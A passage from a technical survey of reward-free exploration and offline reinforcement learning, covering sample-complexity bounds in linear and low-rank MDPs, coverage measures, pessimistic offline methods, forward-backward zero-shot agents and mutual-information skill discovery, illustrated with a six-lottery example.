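The proof bounds the final policy's regret by the total bonus that policy would collect, up to a constant. Bonuses only shrink as data come in, so no policy can collect more after exploration than the best policy could collect, on average, during it. That average is at most about H√(d³H⁴/K) after K episodes, because uncertainty lies in only d directions and each visit reduces it in one of them. Setting this bound equal to ε gives K of order d³H⁶/ε².

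With 10 features, 10 steps and ε = 0.2, the bound is 2.5 × 10¹⁰ episodes, however many states there are. The gain depends on d being small. The earlier example of 100 states and 4 actions is also a linear MDP, with one feature for each of its 400 state-action pairs. Its bound is 1.6 × 10¹⁵ episodes, far above the tabular one.

The theorem covers only rewards that are linear in the features. It also assumes that the transitions are linear, which no amount of data can confirm because the equation has to hold even for states the agent has never visited. Data can refute the assumption, for example if fitting some function of the next state to the features leaves systematic errors.

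### Knowing the reward in advance may not help

In the tabular setting, covering every reward takes about S times as much data as learning for a known one. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, found no such gap in linear MDPs. Their algorithm needs on the order of d²H⁵/ε² episodes when ε is small enough, and they prove that even an agent that knows its reward from the start needs at least on the order of d²H²/ε². These bounds differ only in the power of H, and Wagenmaker and colleagues conjecture that better proofs would lower the first and raise the second until they match.

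The lower bound comes from a problem with a single decision among infinitely many actions, one for every direction in d-dimensional space. An action succeeds with probability 1/2 plus a small amount that depends on how well it lines up with a hidden vector. The vector has d entries, each about ε/√d in size and either positive or negative. A near-optimal agent must get most of the signs right. Whichever action the agent chooses, one try yields only about ε²/d of information in total across the entries, so learning d signs takes about d²/ε² tries.

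So the gap closes because the known-reward problem is harder here, not because covering every reward is easier. With one feature per state and action, d² is S²A², which is more than the S²A needed to cover every reward in a tabular environment.

The algorithm saves a factor of d over Wang and colleagues' algorithm partly by exploring each time step separately, which makes the errors easier to control. It also sorts feature directions by how easily any policy can reach them. If policies reach one group of directions half as often as another, the agent tolerates twice the uncertainty in the first group, so each group adds about the same amount to the regret. But the full bound has a second term, d⁹ᐟ²H⁶/ε, which is larger than the first until ε falls below about 1/3,000 in the example with 10 features. At ε = 0.2, this term is 1.6 × 10¹¹ episodes, more than the older algorithm's bound.

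Wagenmaker and colleagues add that their method can handle nonlinear rewards with little change, provided the agent can look up the reward for any state and action, not only those it has visited.

### Features that fit only the optimal values

Linear transitions are a strong assumption. A weaker one is that Q\*(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, equals an inner product φ(s, a) · θ. Every linear MDP satisfies this. Wang and colleagues show that the weaker assumption isn't enough for efficient reward-free exploration, because some environments that satisfy it require a number of episodes that grows as 2ᴴ.

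The environment is a binary tree. At each step the agent goes left or right, and it knows the whole tree except near the end. Of the 2ᴴ⁻² ways to take the last branch, one leads to a hidden room and the rest lead to a dead end. In the room, one of two actions leads to a goal worth 0.5. The feature vectors of different branches are almost perpendicular, with inner products of at most 0.01, and that many of them fit in a space whose dimension is only polynomial in H. If θ at each step is half the feature vector of the correct choice, then Q\* is 0.5 along the path to the goal and at most 0.01 elsewhere. Rewards of at most 0.02 in size along the way make the linear formula exact.

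The reward function the agent later receives can reveal the route to the room, but not which action to take inside. The agent knows the right action only if it found the room while exploring. After 2ᴴ/100 episodes, the probability that it has found the room is at most 4%. If it hasn't, it has to guess, so its overall chance of a near-optimal policy is at most 52%. With H = 50 steps, 2ᴴ/100 is about 10¹³ episodes.

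Wen and Van Roy (2013) showed that, under the same assumption, an agent that sees rewards while it learns needs only polynomially many episodes in deterministic environments like this tree. Knowing the reward can therefore reduce the data needed exponentially here, but by at most some factors of H in linear MDPs.

The difficulty also disappears if the agent has a simulator that gives the result of any action in any state without the agent having to travel there. In Wang and colleagues' method, the agent picks d state-action pairs at each time step whose features span those of all the others, and queries only these pairs, for a total of dH queries. Once it has the reward, it works backwards from the last step, computing Q\* for these pairs and obtaining the rest by linearity.

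Features that a network learned by predicting optimal returns may therefore not support reward-free exploration, even if they predict those returns perfectly. Researchers also cannot test the assumption during pretraining, because Q\* depends on a reward that has not yet been chosen.

### Mixtures of known models

Zhang, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, assume more about the transitions and nothing about the rewards, except that they lie between 0 and 1. In a linear mixture MDP,

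P(s′ | s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s′ | s, a) + … + θ_d φ_d(s′ | s, a)

where the agent knows the functions φᵢ and has to learn only the weights θᵢ. Suppose an engineer has ten simulators of a robot, each with a different amount of friction, and the real robot behaves like a fixed weighted average of them. The weights are the same in every state, so each step the robot takes is evidence about its behaviour everywhere.

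The better of the two algorithms needs on the order of H⁴d(H + d)/ε² episodes, compared with a proven lower bound of H²d/ε². When H is at least d, the two bounds depend on d and ε in the same way. The agent has no real value function to fit while exploring, so it constructs one by picking, for each state and action it visits, the function of the next state whose expected value it is least sure of. Searching over these functions can be computationally hard when there are many states.

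This is the easiest assumption discussed here to test, because an engineer can compare the predictions of a mixture of explicit models with new data, but someone must first supply the models.

### When the agent has to find the features

A low-rank MDP has the same transition equation as a linear MDP, but the agent doesn't know φ. It gets only a list Φ of candidate feature functions that includes φ. *On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL* (Chen, Modi and colleagues, 2022) covers this case with an algorithm called RFOLIVE, which also works for much more general classes of functions.

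RFOLIVE explores with the reward set to zero everywhere. Every policy then has a true value of zero, so any function that predicts a positive return must be wrong somewhere. The agent searches a set of differences between candidate value functions, picks the function that predicts the highest return, and follows the policy that chooses the actions with the highest predicted values. At some time step, the function's prediction will disagree with its prediction one step later. The agent saves data from that step and discards every function whose average disagreement on that data is large. It stops when the remaining function with the highest predicted return is nearly consistent from one step to the next.

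Once the real reward is given, the agent adds it to each candidate value function, discards those that are inconsistent with the saved data, and acts on the remaining one that predicts the highest return. Chen and colleagues show that the saved data are sufficient. For any candidate that is badly wrong under the new reward, they construct a function that has the same errors and predicts a large return under zero reward. The agent must have discarded that function while exploring, and the data that ruled it out also rule out the bad candidate.

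For low-rank MDPs, the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate feature functions, so a million candidates contribute a factor of about 14. The bound for an earlier algorithm by Modi and co-authors (2021) grew with the 11th power of d and the 14th power of the number of actions. That algorithm also required every part of the feature space to be reachable with reasonable probability under some policy. RFOLIVE doesn't need this, because it tries to identify wrong functions rather than reach every state. However, RFOLIVE isn't computationally efficient in general, and the earlier algorithm is more practical to run.

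In the general case, the guarantee depends on completeness, the assumption that if any function in the class is used as the value of the next step, the expected value one step earlier is also in the class. Low-rank MDPs satisfy this automatically if the class consists of linear functions of the candidate features. For a neural network, nobody can check it without knowing the transitions, and a larger network doesn't necessarily help, since it adds functions that must also satisfy the condition. Chen and colleagues give an example in which RFOLIVE fails without completeness. For a single known reward, the class only needs to contain the optimal value function. Chen and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that this isn't enough when the reward comes later.

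The low-rank assumption provably can't be relaxed very far. Suppose the right features guarantee only completeness for linear functions, and the agent has to find them in a list of candidates. Then no algorithm can succeed in every such environment with a number of samples polynomial in d, H and the logarithm of the list's length, even if it has a simulator and knows the reward.

The table omits constants and logarithms of d, H and 1/ε from the bounds. The last column uses 10 features, 10 steps, 4 actions and ε = 0.2.

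| Result | Transitions | Rewards covered | Episodes | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Linear in known features | Linear | d³H⁶/ε² | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Wagenmaker and colleagues | Linear in known features | Linear | d²H⁵/ε² + d⁹ᐟ²H⁶/ε | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mixture of known models | All | H⁴d(H + d)/ε² | 5 × 10⁷ |
| Chen and colleagues | Linear in features from a list Φ | A class fixed in advance | d³H⁸A log\|Φ\|/ε², plus a term for the reward class | 10¹³ × log\|Φ\| |

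### Coverability

Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, look for a property of the environment itself that makes exploration feasible. Suppose an agent collects data by drawing policies at random from a mixture p. Write d_p(s, a) for the probability that it takes action a in state s at a given time step, and d_π(s, a) for the same probability under a single policy π. The mixture's coverage score is the largest value, over all policies π, of

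Σ d_π(s, a)² / (d_p(s, a) + κ d_π(s, a))

where κ is a small number that limits how much rarely visited states can matter. A low score means that the mixture visits what any policy visits, in roughly similar proportions. The coverability of the environment is the lowest score that any mixture can achieve.

At the outcome step of the six-lottery example, nothing is left to choose. With κ set to zero, the best mixture reaches A, B and C equally often, and the worst case is a "favours" action, with a score of 3 × (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 1.98. If the agent instead sees each outcome as one of a million different photographs, picked at random, there are three million states instead of three. The score is still 1.98, because the probabilities of reaching a state under the action and under the mixture are both divided by a million. Amortila and colleagues contrast this score with the largest value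 of 1/d_p(s) over all states, which the tabular algorithm of Jin and colleagues in effect minimises. That value would rise from 3 to 3 million.

More generally, if a few hidden states generate all the images and each image reveals its hidden state, coverability is at most the number of hidden states times the number of actions. In a low-rank MDP of rank d, it is at most d times the number of actions.

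A low score is useful because errors that are small on the data are then small for every policy. If g is an error between 0 and B, and Ψ is the score, the average of g under any policy is at most

2√(Ψ × average of g² on the data) + ΨκB

Amortila and colleagues propose an algorithm called CODEX to find a good mixture in an unknown environment. It repeatedly fits a model to the data so far, computes a mixture that covers the fitted model, and runs a policy from that mixture. CODEX reaches a score of at most 12HC after about H⁸C³ log|M|/κ⁴ episodes, where C is a version of coverability based on the worst single state and action, and M is the algorithm's list of candidate models.

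This bound does not depend on S, but it is enormous. No score can exceed 1/κ, so the result is informative only if κ is below 1/(12HC). With 10 hidden states, 4 actions and 10 steps, C can be 40, and the formula then gives more than 10²⁷ episodes, even before multiplying by log|M|.

The guarantee also requires the true environment to be on the list of models. If the agent sees through a camera, some model on the list must give the exact probability of every image. Unlike completeness, this assumption can't become false when models are added to the list, and the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. But no test can confirm the assumption. The algorithm also needs a bound on C, and the agent can't measure C before it has explored.

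The coverage score can still be useful even when nobody can verify these conditions. Amortila and colleagues show how to build a mixture of policies one at a time with ordinary reinforcement learning, by rewarding each new policy for going where the earlier ones rarely went. In their experiments, this led standard algorithms to explore widely.

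## When an existing dataset can serve new rewards

Every algorithm described so far collects its own data. Often data already exist, such as the logs of a heating controller or the records of a clinical trial, and letting an agent explore would be slow, expensive or dangerous. Offline reinforcement learning is the study of what an agent can learn from such a fixed dataset without collecting more data.

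A dataset without rewards is a list of transitions, each containing a state, an action and the next state. Given a reward function, the agent computes the reward of every transition and adds it to the list. This relabelling works even if the data come from a system with a different goal, because the transition probabilities don't depend on the goal. But the old goal affected which transitions the system recorded, and a new reward may require transitions that the dataset lacks.

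### Measuring what a dataset covers

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, measure coverage with the concentrability coefficient. For a policy π it is

C(π) = max d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a)

where d_π is the policy's occupancy, d_D(s, a) is the share of the dataset's transitions in which the agent takes a in s, and the maximum runs over all states and actions. If the policy does something that never occurs in the data, the coefficient is infinite. The exploration algorithm of Jin and colleagues keeps a similar ratio below 2SAH for every significant state.

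In the six-lottery example, if a dataset contains all six actions equally often, each action has a coefficient of 6. If it contains only the three "favours" actions, in equal numbers, each of those has a coefficient of 3 and each "splits" action has an infinite coefficient.

The coefficient compares individual states and actions, not whole episodes. Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, and the data come from choosing actions at random. Only about one twenty-step episode in a million takes a given action at every step. But that action makes up half of the data, so the policy that always takes it has a coefficient of 2. Jiang and Xie use this kind of environment to show the problem with importance sampling, an older method that reweights whole episodes and can need exponentially more data as episodes get longer. A method that learns about individual states and actions can combine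 pieces of different episodes into a behaviour that no single episode contains.

The coefficient matters for the same reason as the 2SAH ratio: it limits how much larger the average squared error can be along a policy's path than in the data. If the agent fits a value function for π to n transitions, the error in its estimate of π's return is at most of order

(V/(1 − γ)) × √(C(π) log(|F|/p) / n)

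where V is the largest possible return without the factor 1 − γ, F is the list of candidate value functions and p is the allowed probability of failure. A policy with a coefficient of 60 needs ten times as much data as one with a coefficient of 6. The bound also relies on completeness, the assumption about value functions that RFOLIVE needed too.

### Covering every policy or only a good one

An agent could estimate the return of every policy and choose the policy with the highest estimate. A large error for any one policy could then mislead it, so the dataset must cover every policy it considers. Most early guarantees for offline learning assumed this condition, called all-policy coverage, but it can be impossible to meet. In a tree with A actions at each of H steps, every path ends in its own leaf. Because the data is divided among the leaves, some path has a coefficient of at least Aᴴ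 whatever the dataset. With 4 actions and 10 steps, that is over a million. In a low-rank MDP, some dataset does cover every policy well, but logs kept for another purpose are unlikely to.

Newer methods don't need all-policy coverage because they use pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest return consistent with the data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces pessimism with a single decision among several actions, much like the six lotteries.

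Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 tries of "favours A" and two tries of "splits B and C", and the new reward is (1, 1, 0). The true return of "splits B and C" is 0.5, but one time in four both tries end in B and the estimate is 1.0. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate would then choose "splits B and C" over "favours A", whose estimate is close to 0.9. A pessimistic agent subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each estimate. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives lower bounds of about 0.13 for "splits B and C" and 0.86 for "favours A", so this agent picks "favours A".

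If the lower bounds are valid, the chosen action returns at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as that of any other action. The agent's return therefore falls short of any alternative's by at most the uncertainty about that alternative. Uncertainty about bad actions does not add to the regret. The regret is small under single-policy coverage, where the dataset covers one optimal policy. If the data cover no optimal policy, the agent still does nearly as well as the best policy they do cover.

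With many steps, the agent can't compute C(π), because it depends on transition probabilities the agent doesn't know. Jiang and Xie describe a method that instead keeps every candidate value function that roughly agrees with the data and, for each policy, takes the lowest return that any of them predicts. The bound on its regret relative to any policy in its list has the same form as the error bound above, but with that policy's coefficient in place of the worst one. Completeness has to hold only for the comparison policy, but the candidates must include every policy's true value function.

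Under single-policy coverage, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) proves a regret bound of order √(H³SC\*/n) from n episodes, where C\* is the coefficient of a deterministic optimal policy. In the earlier numerical example, with 100 states, 10 steps and ε = 0.2, a C\* of 4 requires about 10⁷ episodes. Exploring for a fixed list of rewards with 4 actions takes the same number of episodes, because C\* replaces A in the formula.

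### Why a later reward needs more coverage

Data from a well-run system are often ideal for the reward the system was built to maximise. If the system behaves almost optimally, C\* is close to 1. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that in problems with one decision per episode, the error of a pessimistic method then shrinks roughly as 1/N with N samples, much faster than the usual 1/√N. But C\* for the same data may be infinite when the reward changes, because it is then measured against the best policy for the new reward.

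If the reward can be anything, the dataset has to cover an optimal policy for each possible reward. When rewards can depend on actions, every vertex of the occupancy polytope is the only optimum of some reward, so the data must cover every vertex. This amounts to all-policy coverage, because any occupancy is a weighted average of vertices and its coverage coefficient is therefore no larger than the largest vertex coefficient. When rewards depend only on states, pessimism still helps because the dataset can leave out policies that are never the only optimal one, such as the policy that takes the seventh action considered earlier.

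Suppose the dataset contains only the three "favours" actions. Under the reward (1, 1, 0), the best action is "splits A and B", with a return of 1.0. No method can identify this action from the dataset without assuming something about how the actions are related, because swapping the labels of the three untried actions would leave the dataset unchanged. A pessimistic agent chooses "favours A" or "favours B" and has a regret of 0.1. With enough data on the actions in the dataset, its regret is at most 0.1 under any reward between 0 and 1. Picking an untried action at random would give an average regret of 0.33 under (1, 1, 0).

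An assumption about features can fill this gap. With the linear features given earlier, data on the three "favours" actions are enough to estimate all six. Jiang and Xie describe a version of the coefficient that measures only how well the data cover the policy's average features. For "splits A and B", this version is about 2.0 on this dataset instead of infinite.

Guarantees that cover all rewards at once also need confidence bounds that do, as in reward-free exploration. *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines offline versions of reward-free and task-agnostic learning, in which the agent gets a fixed exploration dataset and must plan for rewards that arrive later. It shows that estimating one transition model from the data and planning in it is statistically optimal in both settings.

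An offline agent can fail on a new reward because the data don't contain the states it needs, because they contain those states but not the right actions in them, or because it has too few examples of the reward to identify the task. These problems need different remedies.

### Missing states

*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the source of the data matters. In its framework, ExORL, an agent collects transitions without a reward, a program labels them with a task's reward, and an offline algorithm learns a policy from the labeled data. The experiments used nine ways of collecting data and five learning algorithms in simulated environments, such as a two-legged walker and a robot arm. Datasets normally held a million transitions, and each result was the average of ten training runs.

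For the walker, they compared two datasets, one from an agent that explored without a reward and one from an agent that was learning to stand. They relabelled both for standing, walking, running and flipping, and trained policies with TD3, a standard algorithm with no special protection against gaps in the data. Policies trained on the exploratory data scored 106% higher on average. The data from learning to stand were of little use for the other three tasks, presumably because the agent had rarely been in the states those tasks involve.

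A small share of exploratory data fixed this. In mixed datasets of the same size, TD3 did almost as well on new tasks with 25% exploratory data as with 100%. It also beat the three more cautious offline algorithms on purely exploratory data, while a cautious variant of TD3 did best on data from a single task. This fits the theory, since pessimism helps most where coverage is poor.

Exploring more widely did not always help. For the robot arm, random actions produced better data than any of the eight exploration algorithms, which spent much of their time moving the arm outside its workspace. Collecting transitions in irrelevant states leaves a smaller share of the data for relevant ones, which raises the coefficient of the policies that matter. Scores for walking and running rose as the dataset grew from 100,000 to 10 million transitions, but the gains for running were levelling off before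 the agent reached the best possible performance.

ExORL trained a new policy for every reward. Researchers now mostly use its datasets to train zero-shot agents, which learn once and then produce policies for many rewards. One leading method, forward-backward (FB), learns to predict future visits to states and derives a policy from a task vector.

If important states are missing from the dataset, the agent needs new data. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) lets an FB agent choose where to collect it. The method trains several copies of the network F, which predicts where each policy will go, and a single network B, which describes the states it might reach. The copies share B because rotating F and B together leaves their predictions unchanged, so fully separate copies could have different representations but make the same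 predictions. At regular intervals, the agent compares many task vectors, finds the one whose policy has the most uncertain value, as measured by how much the copies' estimates differ, and follows that policy.

They tested this on 15 tasks in five simulated environments, with ten training runs each. The agent needed less data than an FB agent that followed random task vectors, although the gap was small in the easier cheetah environment. Taking random actions worked much worse than either. The method resembles RF-UCRL, which also explores where its estimates are least certain. But RF-UCRL has a proven bound on its error, whereas the copies here could all give the same wrong estimate.

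New data may also mean retraining from scratch. Jeen reports that FB agents trained on a small, poor dataset and then fine-tuned on a large exploratory one did no better than agents trained from scratch. When agents continued learning by acting in the environment, no method consistently improved on its starting performance after 250,000 further transitions.

### Missing actions in states the data contain

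A dataset can include all the relevant states and still mislead an agent about actions that nobody tried there. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2023) traced this problem in FB agents. The agent learns how often it will visit each state by using its own prediction from the next state onward, assuming it will take whichever action looks best there. If that action isn't in the data, nothing corrects the prediction. Choosing the highest value favours overestimated actions, and further training carries the error back to earlier states. With smaller and lower-quality datasets, the predicted values rose even though the agents' actual returns were low.

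In one test, Jeen and colleagues removed every leftward action from a maze dataset. The remaining data were enough to reach both goals, but the FB agent reached neither because it overvalued the actions it had never seen. They then added a penalty that, for randomly drawn task vectors, lowers the value of actions the agent rates highly and raises the value of actions in the data. With this penalty, the agent reached both goals. A variant lowers the predicted future visits instead of the value.

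They also compared the methods on 17 tasks in four environments, using random samples of 100,000 transitions from three ExORL datasets. On a scale where 1,000 is the maximum, ordinary FB scored 99, FB with the penalty on visits 136, and FB with the penalty on values 148. FB with the penalty on values also did 20% better than conservative Q-learning (CQL), a pessimistic method trained separately on each task's reward. With the full datasets, the three FB scores were almost the same, at 256, 271 and 267.

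These comparisons can help an engineer tell missing actions from missing states. On data from a good exploration algorithm, the penalty on values multiplied the FB score by 2.5, so the data must already have contained the needed information. On 100,000 transitions from random actions, almost every method did badly, including those trained with the task's reward, and no penalty can supply information missing from the data. The penalty was also less successful on narrow datasets from agents pursuing a single task, where it raised the FB score almost sevenfold but only to about two thirds of CQL's score.

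*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) found that penalties solve only part of the problem. FB agents, with or without the penalty on visits, sometimes predicted a negative number of future visits, which is impossible. The paper's method, BREEZE, learns values by estimating how good the best actions in the data are for each task, without evaluating untried actions. It then trains the policy to imitate the data, with more weight on better actions. BREEZE also makes larger changes to the networks, including a diffusion model that can represent several distinct ways of acting in the same state.

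The table gives some of their scores on data from an exploration algorithm called RND.

| Method | Walker, full data | Walker, 100,000 transitions | Quadruped, full data | Quadruped, 100,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 661 | 264 | 671 | 176 |
| FB with penalty on values | 653 | 350 | 609 | 233 |
| BREEZE | 693 | 525 | 725 | 474 |

On the small datasets, BREEZE scored higher than the FB methods in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and environment. With full data, the penalty on values lowered the FB score in 10 of 12 cases, though many of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. This casts some doubt on the earlier finding that penalties don't lower scores when data are plentiful. For the full datasets, Zheng and colleagues report the best average score reached at any point in training. This inflates every method's score, because someone who doesn't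 yet know the reward can't tell when to stop training.

Two papers change what the agent trains on. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) learns features by predicting the next state's features, so they no longer depend on guesses about untried actions. The method does well on datasets with low coverage. Adding FB-style predictions made the resulting policies worse. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) draws its training task vectors from the dataset, so the agent practises tasks that the data show to be achievable. This raised zero-shot performance by 20% on average.

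### Too few examples of the reward

Even when a dataset covers every state and action, the agent still needs a reward to define its task. The reward may be a formula, which the agent can apply to the whole dataset, or a set of states that someone has labelled with rewards. Jeen and colleagues allow up to 10,000 labelled states.

Suppose an agent knows all six lotteries exactly, but has only seen the reward for outcome A, which is 0.5. The full reward could be (0.5, 1, 0), for which "favours B" is best, or (0.5, 0, 1), for which "favours C" is best. If the agent guesses wrong, its regret is 0.7. More transitions won't help it choose, but a single reward label for outcome B would. Labels for rare states are harder to get. If the only rewarding state makes up one in a thousand states in the data, a random sample of 1,000 labels misses it 37% of the time, while 10,000 labels almost never do.

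The labelled states can also be unrepresentative. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) shows this with an FB agent trained on random movements in a ring-shaped area, where the data become sparser with distance from the centre. Inferring the task from these data alone led to poor behaviour, even though the learned representation was expressive enough for the task. The paper proposes finding a task and a policy that are consistent with each other, accounting for how often the policy would visit each state, and this led to much better behaviour in this example.

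## Why mutual-information skills miss some optimal policies

Pretraining can also produce a set of policies instead of a dataset, and the agent then picks the best of them when the reward arrives. The agent usually can't store a policy for every vertex of the occupancy polytope, so it needs a criterion for which policies to learn. A common one is that an observer could tell the policies apart from the states they visit.

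### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, called these policies "options", and most later work calls them "skills". All the skills share one network, which takes a code z as an extra input. The agent draws a code at the start of each episode and uses it until the end.

Suppose one code always leads to state 1 and two other codes always lead to state 2. The agent then has only two skills that matter, whatever the number of codes. Gregor and colleagues measured this with the mutual information between code and state:

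I(s; z) = average of log [p(z | s) / p(z)]

Here p(z) is the probability of drawing code z, and p(z | s) is its probability given the state s. The mutual information is zero if the state and code are independent, and log N if there are N equally likely codes and the state always determines the code.

The agent usually can't compute p(z | s), so it trains a classifier q(z | s), called a discriminator, to guess the code from the state. It then trains the skills with ordinary reinforcement learning, using log q(z | s) − log p(z) as the reward. The average reward never exceeds the mutual information, and equals it when the discriminator is exact. In a small grid world with 30 codes, Gregor and colleagues found that after training, different codes led the agent to different places.

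In *Diversity Is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) developed this into a method called DIAYN, which worked on simulated robots. Its discriminator uses every state in the episode, not only the last one, and the skills get a bonus for acting randomly. DIAYN also draws all codes equally often. The earlier method learned the probabilities, so the more distinctive skills came up more often and got more practice, and the agent soon used only a handful. With DIAYN, a simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips without a reward. Eysenbach and colleagues report that choosing the skill with the largest reward is often enough to do well on a task.

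### Mutual information as distance from the mean

Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) ask which skills a perfect learner would learn. In their abstract model, every possible policy is available from the start, and the learner only assigns a probability p(z) to each. The skills are the policies with a probability above zero.

Write d_z for the occupancy of policy z, and m for the average occupancy, Σ p(z) d_z. By Bayes' rule, p(z | s)/p(z) equals d_z(s)/m(s), so

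I(s; z) = Σ p(z) KL(d_z ‖ m), where KL(d ‖ m) = Σ d(s) log [d(s)/m(s)]

The mutual information is therefore the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the skills from their mean. (This leaves out DIAYN's bonus for acting randomly.) To maximise the mutual information, the learner has to choose policies that are far from the average of all those chosen.

**Every skill is at a vertex.** If a skill's occupancy is not a vertex of the polytope, it is a weighted average of several vertices. The learner can replace the skill with policies at those vertices, dividing its probability among them in the same proportions. This leaves the mean m unchanged but increases the mutual information, because a mixture is closer to m than its parts are on average. In the six-lottery example, a skill that tosses a coin between "favours A" and "favours B" has the occupancy (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), whose divergence from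 (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is 0.150, while each of the two actions alone has a divergence of 0.460. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Adaptation from Skills*, point out that this step depends on the strict convexity of the divergence, which the 2021 paper did not mention.

Since every vertex is the only optimum of some reward, each skill is the best possible policy for some task.

**All skills are equally far from the mean.** For any distribution q over states,

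Σ p(z) KL(d_z ‖ q) = I(s; z) + KL(m ‖ q)

so the average divergence is smallest when q is the mean itself. Now move a little probability from one skill to some other policy. The mutual information changes by the difference between their divergences, times the amount moved. The mean also shifts slightly, but this has almost no effect, because the mean is at the minimum of the average divergence, where the slope is zero. If the other policy is further from the mean than the skill, the move increases the mutual information. At the maximum, then, all the skills have the same divergence from the mean, and no other policy has a larger one.

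Together, the skills therefore visit every state the agent can reach, because a policy that reached a state none of them visits would have an infinite divergence from their average state distribution.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation to prove that every optimal set of skills has the same mean. If a second set of skills is also optimal, each of its skills has a divergence of at most I(s; z) from the first mean. But by the equation, their average divergence from the first mean is I(s; z) plus the divergence between the two means. The divergence between the means must therefore be zero, so they are the same.

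### How many skills there can be

The mean is a list of |S| shares that sum to one, where |S| is the number of states, so it has |S| − 1 free numbers. The common distance is one more unknown, which makes |S| in total. Each skill adds an equation, because its divergence from the mean must equal that distance. After |S| skills, the equations fix all the unknowns, and another vertex can satisfy its equation only by coincidence. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that, without such coincidences, the learner acquires at most |S| distinct skills.

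The polytope can have up to |A|^|S| vertices, where |A| is the number of actions. In the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions, the learner would have at most 10 distinct skills, while the polytope could have up to about a million vertices. Maximising mutual information therefore does not solve the vertex discovery problem in general. Adding more codes doesn't help, because the extra ones only duplicate existing skills.

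The learner can also end up with fewer skills than there are states. Yang and colleagues give an example with three actions, which lead to three states with probabilities (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The learner uses only the first two actions, equally often. The mean of their distributions is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and each has a divergence of 0.253 from it, compared with 0.105 for the third action. But the third action is the most likely to reach the first state. If the reward is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the agent gets an expected reward of 0.2 instead of 0.4.

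In symmetrical environments, more than |S| vertices may be equally far from the mean. Several sets of skills can then have the same mutual information, even though some sets contain nearly identical skills. Yang and colleagues propose choosing among these sets with a second measure, based on how well an observer can tell each skill from all the others.

### The six lotteries

Suppose the learner gives a probability of one third to each of the three "favours" actions in the six-lottery example. The mean is then (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the divergence of each skill is

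0.8 log(0.8 × 3) + 0.2 log(0.1 × 3) = 0.460

using natural logarithms. A "splits" action has a divergence of log(1.5) = 0.405. No policy is further from the mean than the three skills, so the mutual information is at its maximum, and the "splits" actions get a probability of zero. Counting the starting state would multiply all the divergences by γ and change nothing else.

With six equally likely codes, the agent could learn all six actions, but the mutual information would be only 0.433. The agent does better by using two codes for each "favours" action, which keeps the mutual information at 0.460. Yang and colleagues found the same kind of duplication in an example with four codes.

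Three of the six optimal policies are therefore missing. Under the reward (1, 1, 0), "splits A and B" would return 1, but the agent's best skill returns 0.9, and randomising between skills can't improve on that.

How much this matters depends on the rewards. Ji and colleagues draw each state's reward independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, then let the agent pick its best skill. If each reward's variance equals the number of states, the agent's average return is at least about half the mutual information. For the three "favours" actions, this guarantees an average of 0.23, well below the actual average of 1.03.

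| Skills, used equally often | Mutual information | Best return for (1, 0, 0) | Best return for (1, 1, 0) | Average best return, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three "favours" actions | 0.460 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.03 |
| Three "splits" actions | 0.405 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| All six actions | 0.433 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.06 |

One of the missing actions is the best choice for about 23% of these random rewards, but leaving them all out lowers the average return by only 3%. The table also shows that a set of skills with lower mutual information can be more useful. All six actions together have lower mutual information than the three "favours" actions, but do at least as well under every reward. Ji and colleagues make a similar point by comparing two starting states. The agent can reliably reach either of two outcomes from the first state, while from the second it can aim for any of three but sometimes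 misses. The first state has higher mutual information, but the second gives a higher average return when the reward is random.

### Attempts to recover the missing policies

Letting the discriminator see actions as well as states can help, but it doesn't always make the skills cover more vertices of the state polytope. The same counting argument then allows up to |S| × |A| skills. In the six-lottery example this works. If no skill took "splits A and B", the discriminator would immediately recognise a policy that did, so when mutual information is maximal, the skills together take every action. But Eysenbach and colleagues give a counterexample with three states and four actions, where the state polytope has six vertices and the skills cover only three, the same number as without actions. The agent can make skills recognisable through actions that have little effect on which states it visits,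 and these differences don't help if the reward depends only on states.

Another idea is to learn one policy for each state-action pair, with a reward of 1 for taking that action in that state and 0 otherwise. Eysenbach and colleagues show that this can also miss vertices. Their environment has three states, two actions and deterministic transitions, and the agent is equally likely to start in any state. Suppose the later reward is 1 in states 1 and 2 and 0 in state 3. The agent can earn it by staying put whenever it is in state 1 or state 2. But each policy is pretrained to repeat a single transition, so none stays put in both of these states, and none is optimal for this reward.

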